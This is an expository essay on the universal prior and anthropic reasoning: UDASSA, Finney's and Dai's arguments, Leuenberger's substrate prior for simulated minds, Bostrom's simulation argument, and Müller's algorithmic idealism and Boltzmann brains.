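### A program that counts

A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is among the shortest possible. Like ALPHABET, Schmidhuber's program that lists all strings, it eventually prints every observer-moment. If an observer-moment were given the full weight of any program that prints it, everyone should conclude that they are a number printed by a counting program, and nobody could predict anything from the regularities in the world around them.

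Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, reported Dai's answer, which is to add the length of the program that locates the mind to the length of the program that creates it. The counting program is very short, but its locator has to contain the number to stop at, and this address, like an address in the dovetailer's output, can't be much shorter than the observer-moment's own shortest program. Counting therefore doesn't give a shorter description of the observer-moment. A program for our universe does, if Finney's guesses are roughly right, because the brain results mostly from physical laws and the locator only has to find it.

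Counting the length of the program that locates a mind also settles an old puzzle about what counts as a computer. Billions of water molecules collide in a vat in the time it takes a neuron to fire, so someone who picked out the right collisions could match them with the firings of Finney's neurons. But to know which collisions to pick, the locator would more or less have to contain a simulation of his brain, so the vat's contribution to his measure is negligible. Finney (1999) made the same point in *Computability of consciousness*, where he argued that mapping a sofa to Einstein's mind is elaborate, while mapping Einstein's brain to it is simple. He acknowledged that the sofa's mapping could be the shorter one on a peculiar enough reference machine.

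Higgo (1999), in *RE: consciousness based on information or computation?*, objected on the list that the amount of noise around a mind makes no difference, citing Schmidhuber's single program for all universes. Finney had some sympathy with this, because being conscious seems to be an inner quality, and rubbish on either side of a string can't change the string internally. But he replied that anyone who already gives short programs more weight has no special reason to object to penalizing the search needed to find a mind. He added that one could equally penalize run time or the amount of output, and that no single way of measuring a program's contribution stood out as correct.

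Higgo's objection is stronger against the idea that a buried mind is less conscious than against the definition of measure. Only programs that output x and halt count towards m(x), so a program that generates a universe containing x must also include the locator. Whether anyone should use m(x) as the probability of being x remains open.

### Finney's predictions

Finney (2005) listed eight predictions in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*. The first is that a fairly simple program can express the laws and initial conditions of our universe. The next two concern the trade-off between the two parts of the program. The second is that our universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for humans to exist, because every doubling of its volume adds one bit to the average locator and halves the measure of each inhabitant. The third is that no substantially simpler program should produce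 observers nearly as easily as our universe does. If a universe had a program 500 bits shorter than ours and locators only 20 bits longer, its inhabitants would each have 2^480 times our measure, and we should expect to be among them.

Counting leads to three more predictions: there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today, or vastly more conscious animals than people. If aliens outnumbered us by a billion to one and were about as easy to locate, their combined measure would be a billion times ours, and being human would be a remarkable coincidence. The prediction about future people closely resembles the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that the future population is probably not enormous.

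A mind that ran on something much smaller and faster than a brain would be harder to find, so we should be surprised to have one unless such minds were correspondingly numerous. By the brain-packing arithmetic, making a mind a million times smaller in volume adds 20 bits to its locator, and making each of its moments a thousand times shorter adds another 10, so it would take about a billion such moments to equal one of ours in measure. We should also almost never find ourselves in experiences of unusually low measure. Finney's example is being a million-year-old caveman.

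Most of these predictions are hard to test, since nobody knows how many aliens there are or how small a universe could be and still contain people. The prediction about animals is easier to test. On common estimates, insects outnumber people by about a billion to one. A bee's brain is about a million times smaller than a person's, which lowers its measure by about 20 bits, or a factor of a million, but insects as a whole still have roughly a thousand times the combined measure of people. If insects are conscious, the prediction looks false. Finney could answer that they aren't, or that an insect's moments are too unlike ours to belong in the comparison, but either answer makes the result depend on what he counts as an observer.

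### The many-worlds problem

Finney thought the most serious difficulty came from many-worlds physics. The program for a many-worlds universe is short because it doesn't have to specify the outcomes of quantum events. But the locator has to specify which branch the observer is in, and the number of branches grows exponentially as the universe splits at each event. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, he concluded that a many-worlds universe gives each observer practically no measure, and he credited Dai with the objection.

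One solution is to suppose that we exist in a large share of the branches, but Finney thought this might seem absurd. He found it more attractive to suppose that most of our measure comes from universes where each quantum event has only one outcome. He found it ironic that a theory of many universes would then count against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He also knew of no single-outcome interpretation that he considered fully coherent.

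The second way out works only if the outcomes aren't really random. Suppose a million quantum events, each with two equally likely outcomes, shaped the observer. In a many-worlds universe, the locator needs a million bits to specify the branch. In a single-outcome universe with true randomness, the universe's program needs those bits instead, to specify how each event turned out, so the total is the same. Only a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random, avoids the million bits. So the objection applies to any genuine quantum randomness, not just to many worlds. Finney accepted that on this solution everything that has ever seemed random, including which sperm reached which egg, followed from a small seed fixed before the big bang. The speed prior has the same consequence for a different reason.

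The penalty is smaller than a count of branches suggests, because m(x) is a sum over programs. Suppose that a thousand two-way events in a distant galaxy make no difference to someone's observer-moment. Then 2^1,000 branches contain it, each with a locator 1,000 bits longer than it would otherwise be, and their weights add up to that of a single locator without those bits. Only randomness that affects whether the observer-moment occurs and what it contains adds to the penalty. An observer-moment encoded in N bits has at most 2^N versions, so once a locator has reached an observer of this size, specifying the version takes no more than about N bits on average.

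But listing the observer-moment directly also takes about N bits. If quantum noise determines most of the detail in a brain, the two-part program may be barely shorter than the direct listing, and Finney's estimate of under 1,000 bits for the locator is far too low. If a two-part program totaled 3,000 bits, everything in a person's memory, including every coin toss they remember, would have to follow from those 3,000 bits.

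Christiano hoped that quantum mechanics would support the view. The Born rule gives the probability of an outcome as the square of a number called the outcome's amplitude. If the number of ways to specify an observer-moment in the many-worlds universe is proportional to this square, the observer-moment's measure will match the Born probability. He expected the proportionality to be a geometrical question that would be easy to verify or refute for any given way of picking out observer-moments, though one would still have to rule out other short ways of specifying them. He said he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse if the Born rule didn't follow.

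A commenter asked Christiano whether simplicity would make people see ten heads in a row more often than one time in 1,024. He replied that it might, very slightly, and that Solomonoff induction has the same feature. Specifying the person who sees any given run of ten tosses takes about 10 bits, and an instruction to make all ten heads is unlikely to be shorter. For a thousand tosses, specifying the person takes about 1,000 bits and the instruction would be far shorter, but someone who saw a thousand heads should suspect the coin anyway.

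### Conspicuous people and thick computers

In the example above, Ann counts for 1,024 times as much as Ben, though she is no more real or conscious than he is. Issa Rice's notes on the view, *UDASSA*, describe how this could happen on Earth. If locators use coordinates that start from some natural origin, a person nearer the origin has a shorter address, and each bit saved doubles their measure. Even walking through a park could change a person's measure. People have suggested that living near a black hole or beneath a giant arrow could have a similar effect. Christiano accepted that the view implies such effects, but he expected most landmarks to matter little, because the locator would have to include a definition of "supermassive black hole" before it could use one.

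The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supported the objection with a bet. Someone wakes up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and the locator for room 2 is longer by enough to make room 1 three times as probable. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected value of $5. But the person takes the bet both times, so every repetition of the experiment loses $40. Carlsmith doesn't believe that he would walk out and discover three times out of four that he had been in room 1, and he sees no reason why the length of a room number in binary should affect the odds.

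The best reply concerns infinite universes. If infinitely many people are having your present experience, you can't give each of them the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Locators avoid this problem, since Kraft's inequality keeps their total weight within 1 however many there are. Carlsmith grants that this is a real advantage, and that sensible probabilities in such a universe probably require some unequal weighting. For finite cases, a defender could say that nobody knows whose locator is shortest, so everyone should treat the candidates as about equally likely. That gives sensible bets in the room case, but only because it doesn't use the universal prior.

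Computers raise a version of the same problem. Christiano imagined a mind running on a computer two atoms thick that then splits down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same mind. If each mind counts as one, the number of minds doubles at some point during the split, and it is hard to say when. Weighting minds by their locators avoids this jump. Before the split, the mind has two equally short locators, one through each layer. Afterwards there are two minds with one such locator each. If each locator of length l contributes a weight of 2^(−l), the total is 2 · 2^(−l) both before and after.

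So a mind on the thick computer has twice the measure of an identical mind on a thin one. This contradicts substrate independence, the common assumption that what a computer is made of makes no difference to the mind running on it. Finney (1999) had already noticed the conflict in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*. Christiano considered it an advantage, having found that his earlier treatment of simulated minds was inconsistent. Dai asked him whether he would be indifferent between moving to a computer half as thick and letting a coin toss decide whether to shut him down. Both halve his measure, but only the coin toss seems to put him at risk.

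The result also depends on the locator pointing to atoms. A locator could instead find the computer once and then follow the computation, and losing a layer of atoms would then hardly change the locator's length. Carlsmith asks why thickness should matter if the shortest locator picks from a list of computers or causal structures. Until someone knows which kind of locator is shortest, the thick computer only illustrates what UDASSA might imply and can't count as evidence for or against it.

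Measure also makes no difference to how anything feels. Finney (1999), replying to Dai on the same list, imagined spending half his days with a big, high-measure brain and half with a small one, and wondered whether he should be puzzled on the small-brain days. Dai (1999) conceded that perhaps he should, but pointed out that nobody can directly experience their own measure. Dai thought measure was useful for explaining why one is this person and not some creature of much lower measure, but not for drawing new conclusions about who one is, because one already knows that.

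### The number 3

The number 3 has a far shorter program than any person does. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney summarized the view as implying that you are more likely to be an information object of high measure. He acknowledged that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. If a program for 3 takes 20 bits and yours takes 3,000, the number's measure is 2^2,980 times yours.

Finney replied that being a number is too unlike being conscious for us to make sense of it, so we should compare ourselves only with things of a similar nature and complexity. This is legitimate conditioning on what one knows, as when Schmidhuber discards the universes that don't contain the observer. But requiring a similar nature is enough to exclude the number 3, and requiring a similar complexity also excludes very simple minds, which are the minds the prior favours most.

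Without the second restriction, UDASSA implies that an observer is very unlikely to be human if the simplest mind is much simpler than a human one. Suppose some mind has a 1,000-bit program and a typical human observer-moment takes 3,000 bits. The simple mind then has 2^2,000 times the measure of the human moment, while the number of human moments that have ever occurred is well below 2^100. Someone who knew only that they were an observer should therefore be practically certain that they were not human. We are human, so either no mind is that simple, or human moments take far fewer bits than they seem to, or measure is not the probability of being someone. Finney's third prediction is in effect the first option, that no universe yields much simpler observers.

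Carlsmith raises a related puzzle about why, under UDASSA, one is an observer at all. A locator that picks out a person's observations seems to need high-level concepts such as "observer", which take many bits to define. A locator that uses only the terms already in the physics would be more likely to pick out a quark. He admits that other theories of which observer one should expect to be don't explain why one is an observer either. But they take that fact for granted, whereas UDASSA assigns a probability to every string, including the ones that describe quarks.

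### Does the shortest program have two parts?

All the arithmetic so far assumes that the shortest way to produce an observer-moment is to specify a universe and then a locator. Carlsmith separates this into two assumptions. The first is that the shortest program simulates a world and then extracts someone's observations from it. The second is that the simulation and the extraction take up separate stretches of the program, so that we can hold the world's bits fixed and compare the locators.

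He considers the first assumption more plausible than the second, but he is not confident of either. The first could be wrong because direct copying and world-plus-locator are only the options that come to mind, and the prior covers everything a computer can do. The second could be wrong because a program might save bits by using the same stretch of code both to describe the world and to locate someone in it. For example, the bits that encode the laws of physics could also serve as a coordinate. Whoever lived at that coordinate would have an extremely short locator, for no reason connected with their life or surroundings.

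Part of the view holds without these assumptions. The measure of an observer-moment is m(x), whatever its shortest program looks like, and Christiano told a critic that he applies the simplicity prior to a subjective state rather than to a world with a pointer in it. Any two-part program still gives a lower bound on m(x), and finding a shorter program of another kind would only raise that bound. But lower bounds on two measures don't determine their ratio, so we can't say that Ann counts for 1,024 times as much as Ben unless we know that neither has a much shorter program of another kind. All of Finney's predictions except the first depend on such ratios.

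Even with both assumptions, the form of the locator can change the answer. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether one person wakes up in an empty room (heads) or two people wake up in identical rooms (tails), and you are one of the people who wake up. If a locator gives a position in space, all three possible people have locators of about the same length, so each gets a third of the probability and heads has a probability of 1/3. If a locator instead selects from the people in a given world, the person in the heads world needs no further bits, and each of the two in the tails world needs one more. The weights are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and heads has a probability of 1/2. Philosophers have argued for decades over these two standard answers to this kind of problem. Rice's notes include both calculations but don't settle which is right.

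Carlsmith complains that enthusiasts tend to assume whichever locator gives the answer they already wanted. He says that a guess about the shortest locator on an unspecified machine is only a guess, unlike an ordinary rough calculation, which is a smaller version of the exact one. He seems right about most of the detailed predictions. The counting program is different because its lower limit on address length applies to every kind of locator.

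### Why Dai gave the view up

Dai no longer holds the view, and explains why with a thought experiment in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007). A mad scientist has scanned your brain and imprisoned you in a computer simulation. He rolls a fair ten-sided die and asks whether it landed on 0. If your answer is right, he will support your family, who are outside the simulation. But if the die did land on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

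There are 100 copies of you across the ten equally likely outcomes, and 91 of them are in the outcome where the die shows 0. By ASSA, you should be 91 per cent sure of a 0. But your family gets support in one of the ten outcomes if you answer yes, and in nine if you answer no. Dai would answer no, because he cares about how often his family is supported, and the number of copies of him in each outcome doesn't affect that. He suspects that ASSA seems right only because nobody has yet been able to copy minds, so the measure of one's own moments has always been proportional to the measure of the outcomes one can affect.

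Finney replied on the list that the experiment shows less than Dai thinks. If the copies lived apart for some days and became 91 different people, it would be compelling to think that you were probably one of the 91, yet you would still answer no for your family's sake. So people can have a good probability and rightly set it aside in this choice. Another participant, Stathis Papaioannou, said the case is lopsided because the scientist duplicates you and not your family. If each copy that answered correctly got a reward for itself, the copies would matter.

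A believer in ASSA can also reach Dai's answer by dividing the credit among the copies. With probability 0.91 you are one of 91 copies whose joint answer helps one family, so your share of a correct yes is worth 0.91/91, or 0.01. With probability 0.09 you are the only copy, so a correct no is worth 0.09. This favours no by 9 to 1, as Dai says. But the number of copies cancels, because the calculation multiplies by it once and divides by it once. This supports Dai's response to Finney that if we end up ignoring the probability that ASSA gives, we may as well work with the measures of outcomes from the start.

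Dai has another reason for doubting that measure can replace ordinary expectation. Suppose someone copies you at noon and then copies the copy at one o'clock. UDASSA assigns a measure to each of the three people who exist at two o'clock. It doesn't determine whether you, before noon, should expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3, because nothing in it links one observer-moment to the next. In his 1999 exchange with Finney, Dai had been willing to accept this and called the forward flow of consciousness an illusion.

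Dai also doubted the universal prior itself. A device that could tell whether any program halts would be uncomputable, so the prior gives a world containing one a probability of zero, and no evidence could raise it. In Finney's summary of the challenge, nobody should build a theory of all universes on this prior without being certain that such devices are impossible. Finney kept the view despite this and his other worries. One of those was the choice of reference machine, where he hoped that one machine would someday prove to be the natural one. Dai replaced ASSA with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the best results across all the worlds it affects and never has to ask which observer it is.

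## Simulated, copied and accidental minds

The copies in Dai's thought experiment were identical. Other writers have applied the universal prior to minds that are alike inside but have different origins. One might have grown in a human body, while the other runs as software or came together by chance in empty space. If you can't tell from the inside which of these you are, the prior might give the odds of each, because a program may need more bits to locate one than the other.

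### The room with two doors

Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, imagines a penniless philosopher who lets a scientist scan his brain and simulate him, his body and his room on a supercomputer. The two versions talk by video until they agree that neither knows which is the original. Each room has a red door and a blue door. The original gets a large reward if he leaves by the red door and nothing if he leaves by the blue one. The simulated version is tortured to death if he leaves by the red door and dies painlessly if he leaves by the blue one. The reward is not large enough to make up for the torture.

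Neither of them can observe anything that settles who is who, so Leuenberger turns to program length. He represents the philosopher's experience as a mathematical structure, Q. It includes only what one can describe, such as how similar two colours look, and leaves out the redness of red. He assumes that simple rules generate the universe and that Q results from how the mind functions. The shortest program for Q then has four components, the last three of which serve as a locator.

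| Component | What it does | Length for software compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the physical history of the universe | The same |
| 2 | Finds the mind in that history | About the same |
| 3 | Works out from the physical events there which computations the mind performed | Longer |
| 4 | Computes Q from those computations | About the same |

The difference in component 3 determines the result. Leuenberger argues that in a brain, a program that identifies the movement of electric charges is already fairly close to describing what the neurons are doing. In a supercomputer, the same program identifies only binary currents, and it needs further instructions to interpret them as numbers that, beneath several layers of software, represent the shapes and voltages of virtual neurons.

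If these instructions take 20 bits, the odds are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of being the original. Leuenberger thinks real software would add far more than 20 bits, so his philosopher leaves by the red door and takes the money. He admits the choice would be harder if the copy ran on neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons directly and needs no complicated software.

But the simulated philosopher reasons in the same way, so he probably leaves by the red door too. If both choose red, one gets a reward and the other dies under torture every time, not once in a million times. Dai's die and Carlsmith's bet raised the same difficulty. If both philosophers count equally, red is a bad policy even if each is right to think himself the original. Leuenberger can defend it only if the simulated philosopher's torture matters much less. He believes it does, because he thinks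 the simulated philosopher is much less conscious.

### A thousand simulated people for every real one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three claims is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate their ancestors, the survivors almost never run such simulations, or we almost certainly live in one. He counts each person equally, so if there are S simulated people and R real ones, the probability of being simulated is S/(S + R). With 1,000 simulated people for every real one, that probability is 99.9 per cent.

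Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, replaces the count with a weighted count. Write φ for the complete physical history of the universe, and m(a|φ) for the probability that a random program outputs the mind-state a when the machine is also given φ. A substrate is the kind of physical device that a mind runs on. The substrate-dependent factor of a group of minds on one substrate is the average of m(a|φ) over their mind-states. With f(S) and f(R) as the factors for simulated and real people, the probability of being simulated becomes

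S · f(S) / (S · f(S) + R · f(R))

The length of the program for the universe cancels, because the simulating computers are in the same universe as the real people.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 simulated people per real one, and that extracting a simulated mind takes 20 more bits. Then f(S) is 2^(−20) times f(R), and the odds of being simulated are 1,000 to 1,048,576, or about 1 to 1,000. The probability of being simulated falls from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If extracting a simulated mind took only 10 more bits, the odds would be about even. If it took 20 fewer bits, they would be about a billion to one in favour of being simulated.

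Leuenberger concludes that Bostrom's three options are a false trilemma, because we could be unlikely to live in a simulation even if simulations are numerous. This follows if one accepts the universal prior as the probability of being someone. But using the formula requires estimates of its two factors, which Leuenberger says he can't make without a final theory of physics and a better understanding of the brain.

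The formula also depends on the kind of locator, since f(S) can vary with S. If locators use coordinates in space and time, adding more simulated people doesn't lengthen anyone's address, and the odds of 1 to 1,000 stand. But component 2 in the 2021 essay recognizes minds of a certain substrate and picks one by something like an identification number. With a thousand times as many simulated people, that number takes about 10 more bits, so each person's weight falls by a factor of about a thousand, which cancels the increase in their number. If simulated and real people are on separate lists, the odds of being simulated are about 1 to 1,000,000 however many simulations there are.

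### Whether software is harder to find

A program that extracts a simulated mind can use the whole of φ, the history of the universe, which contains the simulator's source code, its manuals and the computer on which its programmers inspected the virtual neurons. The program can look these up instead of containing them, so the complexity of the software needn't add to its length. It needs only enough bits to find the right file and use it. Leuenberger's assumption that a simulated mind takes more bits to extract is plausible for someone who has only a record of the currents in a chip.

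The brain may also be harder to read than Leuenberger suggests. A program can't read the strength of a synapse or the effect of a hormone from moving charges, and it has to separate the events that matter to the mind from a great deal of chemistry that doesn't. A simulator already stores the relevant quantities as numbers in a regular format. It is therefore unclear which substrate has the shorter locator, or by how many bits. Leuenberger allows that a mind on neuromorphic hardware or a quantum computer could be more probable than a biological one.

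Another difficulty arises when the simulated mind is a copy. Let a be the state of the original and b the state of the copy. One way to compute b from the history φ is to find a first and then work out b from a. So

K(b|φ) ≤ K(a|φ) + K(b|a) + a constant

Leuenberger (2017) uses this inequality to show that if b is much harder to extract from φ than a, then b is also hard to compute from a. The inequality also limits how much harder a copy can be to extract than its original. If 15 bits are enough to turn the original's state into the copy's, then extracting the copy's state takes at most 15 bits more than extracting the original's, plus the constant, however complicated the simulator is. At the moment of a perfect scan, the two states are the same string, and the prior gives this string one weight, m(a). A large penalty for software is therefore possible only for digital minds that have no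 close biological twin, or for copies that have since changed in ways that are hard to compute.

In the two-door case, both philosophers have the same experience Q, so Q has a single weight. The odds of a million to one compare two sets of programs for the same string, those that reach Q through the brain and those that reach it through the computer. One can take these odds as a reason to believe the brain explanation, but not as a reason to think that Q itself comes in a strong version and a weak one.

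### Less probable and less conscious

Leuenberger argues from probability to consciousness using an example of two places, A with a thousand people and B with ten. If you knew only this, you would think yourself a hundred times as likely to be at A as at B, and A also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. He infers that the probability of being a mind is proportional to how much consciousness it has. He rejects interpreting this probability as the probability of being conscious at all, because that would allow for people who wrongly believe they are conscious.

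In the example, more people at A make it more probable that you are there, but a higher probability of being somewhere doesn't imply more consciousness there, because a short address also raises that probability. Leuenberger's rule would make Ann 1,024 times as conscious as Ben merely because her locator is 10 bits shorter. He applies the rule only to differences in substrate, but the prior counts every bit of the program alike. The two philosophers also couldn't notice any difference, since they function in the same way. Leuenberger could reply that quantity of consciousness is like the number of people having an experience, which none of them can feel either. Calling the copy "less conscious" would then only restate that it has a lower measure, and would leave open whether its pain matters less.

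The answer matters because, if his reasoning were right, a mind's moral standing could depend on how awkwardly its software stores its variables. In the 2017 paper he proposes that a mind-state a should weight the welfare of another state b by about 2^(−K(b|a)), so that states count for more when they are easier to compute from one's own. He would judge whether a teleporter kills its user by comparing the average weight of the traveller's state the day after the trip with the weight it would have had if the traveller had stayed at home. Teleportation would be acceptable if the ratio were near 1 and equivalent to suicide if it were near 0. He also suggests that engineers could build digital minds on a substrate with an extremely low factor, so that people could exploit them without concern. He says digital minds should have appropriate rights until someone has built such a substrate and calculated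 its factor.

### An observer without a universe

Müller rejects the question of which copy you are. In his theory an observer is its current state, a finite bit string x, and nothing more. The state grows by one bit at a time, and the chance that the next bit is b is

P(b|x) = P(xb)/P(x)

Here P(x), like M(x), is the probability that a randomly programmed machine's output starts with x, but adjusted so that the chances of a 0 and a 1 coming next add up to 1. Müller accepts a prediction only if it holds on every universal machine. His rule links one moment to the next, which UDASSA does not do, and it needs no weight for the starting state.

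*Algorithmic Idealism* opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate him. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs because the patient already knows every relevant fact about the world, namely that there will be a body and later a computer running a program. Müller thinks the patient has asked a real question that physics doesn't answer. Nobody else can check the answer either, since the simulated patient will report having woken up whatever happened to the original. Müller hopes for indirect support from a theory's correct predictions in ordinary physics, which would give some reason to trust it on questions whose answers only the person concerned can find out.

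The theory therefore has to explain why there seems to be a world at all. If an observer's state so far is a row of n ones, the chance that the next bit is a 0 is about 1/n for most values of n, so a regularity that has lasted a long time will probably continue. Müller proves a similar result for probabilistic laws. If μ is any computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences of bits, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for it, then with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances of what the observer sees next converge to those that μ gives.

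Once this has happened, the observer can predict its future by imagining a machine that runs the program for μ. The machine starts in a simple state, reads random bits, performs long computations in its memory and occasionally outputs a bit of the observer's state. Müller identifies the computation in memory with what the observer calls the external world. Its simple beginning corresponds to the Big Bang, and the short program to the laws of physics. The program for μ must also specify which part of the computation is the observer's state, so K(μ) includes the bits of a locator. Finney's two-part program therefore also describes the world an observer will seem to live in, and Müller does not have to assume that any such universe exists.

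The theorem favours each simple law over each complicated one, but it doesn't show that most observers will see simple laws. It guarantees a law of 1,000 bits a probability of at least 2^(−1,000), which is practically zero. The guarantee for a law of 1,100 bits is lower by a factor of 2^100, but there could be 2^100 times as many laws of that length. Müller says he doesn't know whether the chances settle on some computable law with a total probability of 1. His proofs also assume that observers never forget anything, since their states only get longer. He calls these postulates deficient and is working on a version that allows forgetting.

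### Probabilistic zombies

If every observer has a private rule for what comes next, two observers might not share a world. Suppose Alice sees a world with stable laws, containing something she calls Bob that carries a growing bit string. Her world's laws give the probabilities for what she will see happen to that string, while Müller's rule gives the probabilities for what an observer whose state is that string will experience. So even if Alice is almost certain to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, it doesn't immediately follow that Bob himself is likely to see it.

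Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities approach each other as Bob's string gets longer, provided that Bob survives in Alice's world and forgets nothing. A long string contains enough evidence to infer the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it by universal induction. A state that is too simple lacks this evidence, and Müller conjectures that the probabilities will generally differ when K(x), the complexity of Bob's state, is much smaller than the number of bits needed to describe those laws and locate Bob in Alice's world. In that case, he calls Bob a probabilistic zombie for Alice.

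The name "zombie" is misleading, because these zombies don't lack experience. In *Algorithmic Idealism* Müller renames them probabilistic changelings and gives the example of Charlie, a being in a world simulated by a computer on your desk. Charlie's state is complex enough to identify the laws of her world. You then put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. This doesn't change her state at that moment or the probabilities of what she sees next, and she will almost certainly not see a rabbit. The figure on your screen does see the rabbit, but it now represents a very improbable continuation of Charlie. Müller says you have no reason to think this figure is any less conscious than Charlie was.

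### Brains that form by chance

In a large enough universe, random fluctuations of matter occasionally produce a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived object in the same state as a human brain, with false memories of a life on a planet. Some cosmological models contain far more of these than ordinary brains. Müller imagines that Bob lives on a planet in a universe with 10^90 fluctuations that match his current state exactly, each about to experience chaos. If Bob gives each copy the same probability, he should be practically certain that he is about to experience chaos too.

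In Müller's theory, Bob is the state x that all the copies share, not any one of them. He can ask only which bits will come next, and that depends on which continuation of x has short programs. A program that describes the laws and finds Bob on his planet gives the ordinary continuation. Müller considers two ways a program could find a fluctuation instead. It could search the universe in some simple order for anything that looks like a growing observer state, but it would be very unlikely to find x in particular. Or it could search for x itself, but then it must contain a description of x and be at least K(x) bits long. Müller concludes that the fluctuations are zombies and have no effect on what anyone will experience.

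The second case is closer than Müller makes it sound. His condition for a zombie is that K(x) be *much* smaller than the description of the world and the locator, and he shows only that K(x) can't be larger. Suppose the program for Bob on his planet takes 3,000 bits. Another program could find Bob there, search for a fluctuation in the same state and follow that one. If the additional instructions take 50 bits, which is a guess, the chance of chaos is about 2^(−50), or one in 10^15, small enough for Bob to ignore. Müller is right that the number of fluctuations makes no difference. To follow the second match or the billionth, the program has to include that match's number, and by Kraft's inequality the weights of all these numbers add up to at most 1, whether there are ten matches or 10^90.

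Some cosmologists reject models with too many Boltzmann brains because we evidently aren't Boltzmann brains. On Müller's account they can't do this, since such a model predicts the same experiences as any other. The physicist Sean Carroll has a less radical reply to the problem, which doesn't require anyone to give up the external world. He argues that if a theory gives you reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain, it also gives you reason to distrust the memories and observations that led you to the theory.

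### What one may do to a simulation

On Müller's view, starting a simulation doesn't create an observer and stopping it doesn't kill one, because observer states are abstract patterns, like numbers. Whether torturing a simulated being is wrong then depends on whether the simulation raises someone's chance of suffering. Müller distinguishes closed simulations, which receive only random bits from outside after they start, from open ones.

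In a closed simulation, where nobody outside intervenes, the being's state is at first too simple to identify the simulated world. The being then counts as a zombie, and any torture shown on the screen doesn't represent what an observer is likely to undergo. Later its state becomes complex enough to identify that world, and its chance of suffering is high. But this chance depends on which programs are short, and running a program doesn't make it shorter. Müller compares running a closed simulation to watching a war documentary, which harms none of the soldiers. In an open simulation, where people intervene or talk to the being, the shortest explanation of its states will eventually include those people and their world. Their decisions then affect its chance of suffering, and torturing it is a real crime.

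Leuenberger excuses the treatment of a simulated mind if the mind is hard to extract from the hardware, whereas Müller excuses it if the mind is cut off from us. It is unclear how Müller's distinction applies to the patient who pays to be scanned. A simulation of him could run without any contact and would then be closed by definition, but his memories are of our world, and the shortest program for his state probably generates our world along the way. Müller does expect the transition between open and closed simulations to be gradual. The excuse for closed simulations also depends entirely on the claim that patterns need no physical realization. Someone who thinks that a mind exists only when something runs it will conclude that the programmers caused the torture.

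Kelvin McQueen and Müller debate that claim in a joint paper, *Realism about the external world* (2026). Most philosophers who think that a person is a pattern also hold that the pattern is realized in a particular brain at a particular place. Müller denies this and describes the person as an "unembedded pattern". McQueen, who believes in a fundamental physical world, objects to both the framework and its treatment of Boltzmann brains. They report that the objections led to new developments in the theory, and leave readers to decide whether it meets them. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which also sets out the view, acknowledges that the first version overstated it in several places. It presents the view as an active research program, not a settled solution.

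### Simple minds and complex ones

Leuenberger's and Müller's arguments both apply only to sufficiently complicated minds. Leuenberger notes that if an experience contains less information than the program that locates it in a universe, as might be true of an animal with very few neurons, the shortest program for it doesn't include the universe. Müller's zombies are states too simple to identify the world in which someone else sees them. If our universe and a locator take 3,000 bits, a mind with a 1,000-bit program falls below both thresholds. Leuenberger's comparison of substrates doesn't apply to it, and Müller's rule gives it no particular reason to expect what our physics predicts. The simplest mind would very likely fall below both thresholds too, so its probability would depend little on whether a brain or a computer in our universe also produced it.

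The physicist Travis Garrett's observer class hypothesis proposes that observers make up most of the information that exists, so one should expect to be a complex mind rather than a simple one. This depends on what counts as a piece of information. If every bit string counts equally, nearly all of them are patternless, so observers are the majority only if patternless strings can be observers. Equal counting also fails, as before, if there are infinitely many possible observers.

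Even if the simplest mind is the most probable individual, complex observers could together be more probable under the universal prior if there were enough of them. Matching the probability of one mind with a 1,000-bit program would take 2^2,000 observer-moments of 3,000 bits each, which is far more than humans have ever had.

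## How the choice of universal machine changes the ranking

On one reference machine, Ann's locator is 400 bits long and Ben's is 410. On another machine Ben's could be shorter, and he would then have the higher measure. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter any complexity, so it rules out a reversal when the gap is large enough, but ten bits is far too small.

### How large a gap the theorem protects

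Suppose that V needs a translator of s bits to run U's programs, and U needs one of t bits to run V's. For any two minds x and y,

K_V(y) − K_V(x) ≥ K_U(y) − K_U(x) − (s + t)

because moving from U to V can lengthen x's shortest program by at most s bits and shorten y's by at most t. If y is more complex than x on U by more than s + t bits, it is also more complex on V. If the gap is smaller, the order can reverse. Two languages that need translators of 100,000 bits in each direction are therefore sure to agree only about minds whose complexities differ by more than 200,000 bits.

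Changing the universal machine can change the odds between two minds by a factor of up to 2^(s + t). The same limit holds for the odds between two groups of minds, because the translators limit how much each member's probability can change.

A bound of this kind can be true but too loose to be useful. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that learns from data generated by one machine's universal prior and then predicts data from another's. If the theorem's constant is c, the weight of a single hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 4^c, and the guarantee on the predictor's performance multiplies its remaining training error by this factor. The guarantee has the same form for every pair of machines, but if c is 100, the factor is about 10^60, and the training error would have to be around 10^-60 or smaller for the guarantee to be useful.

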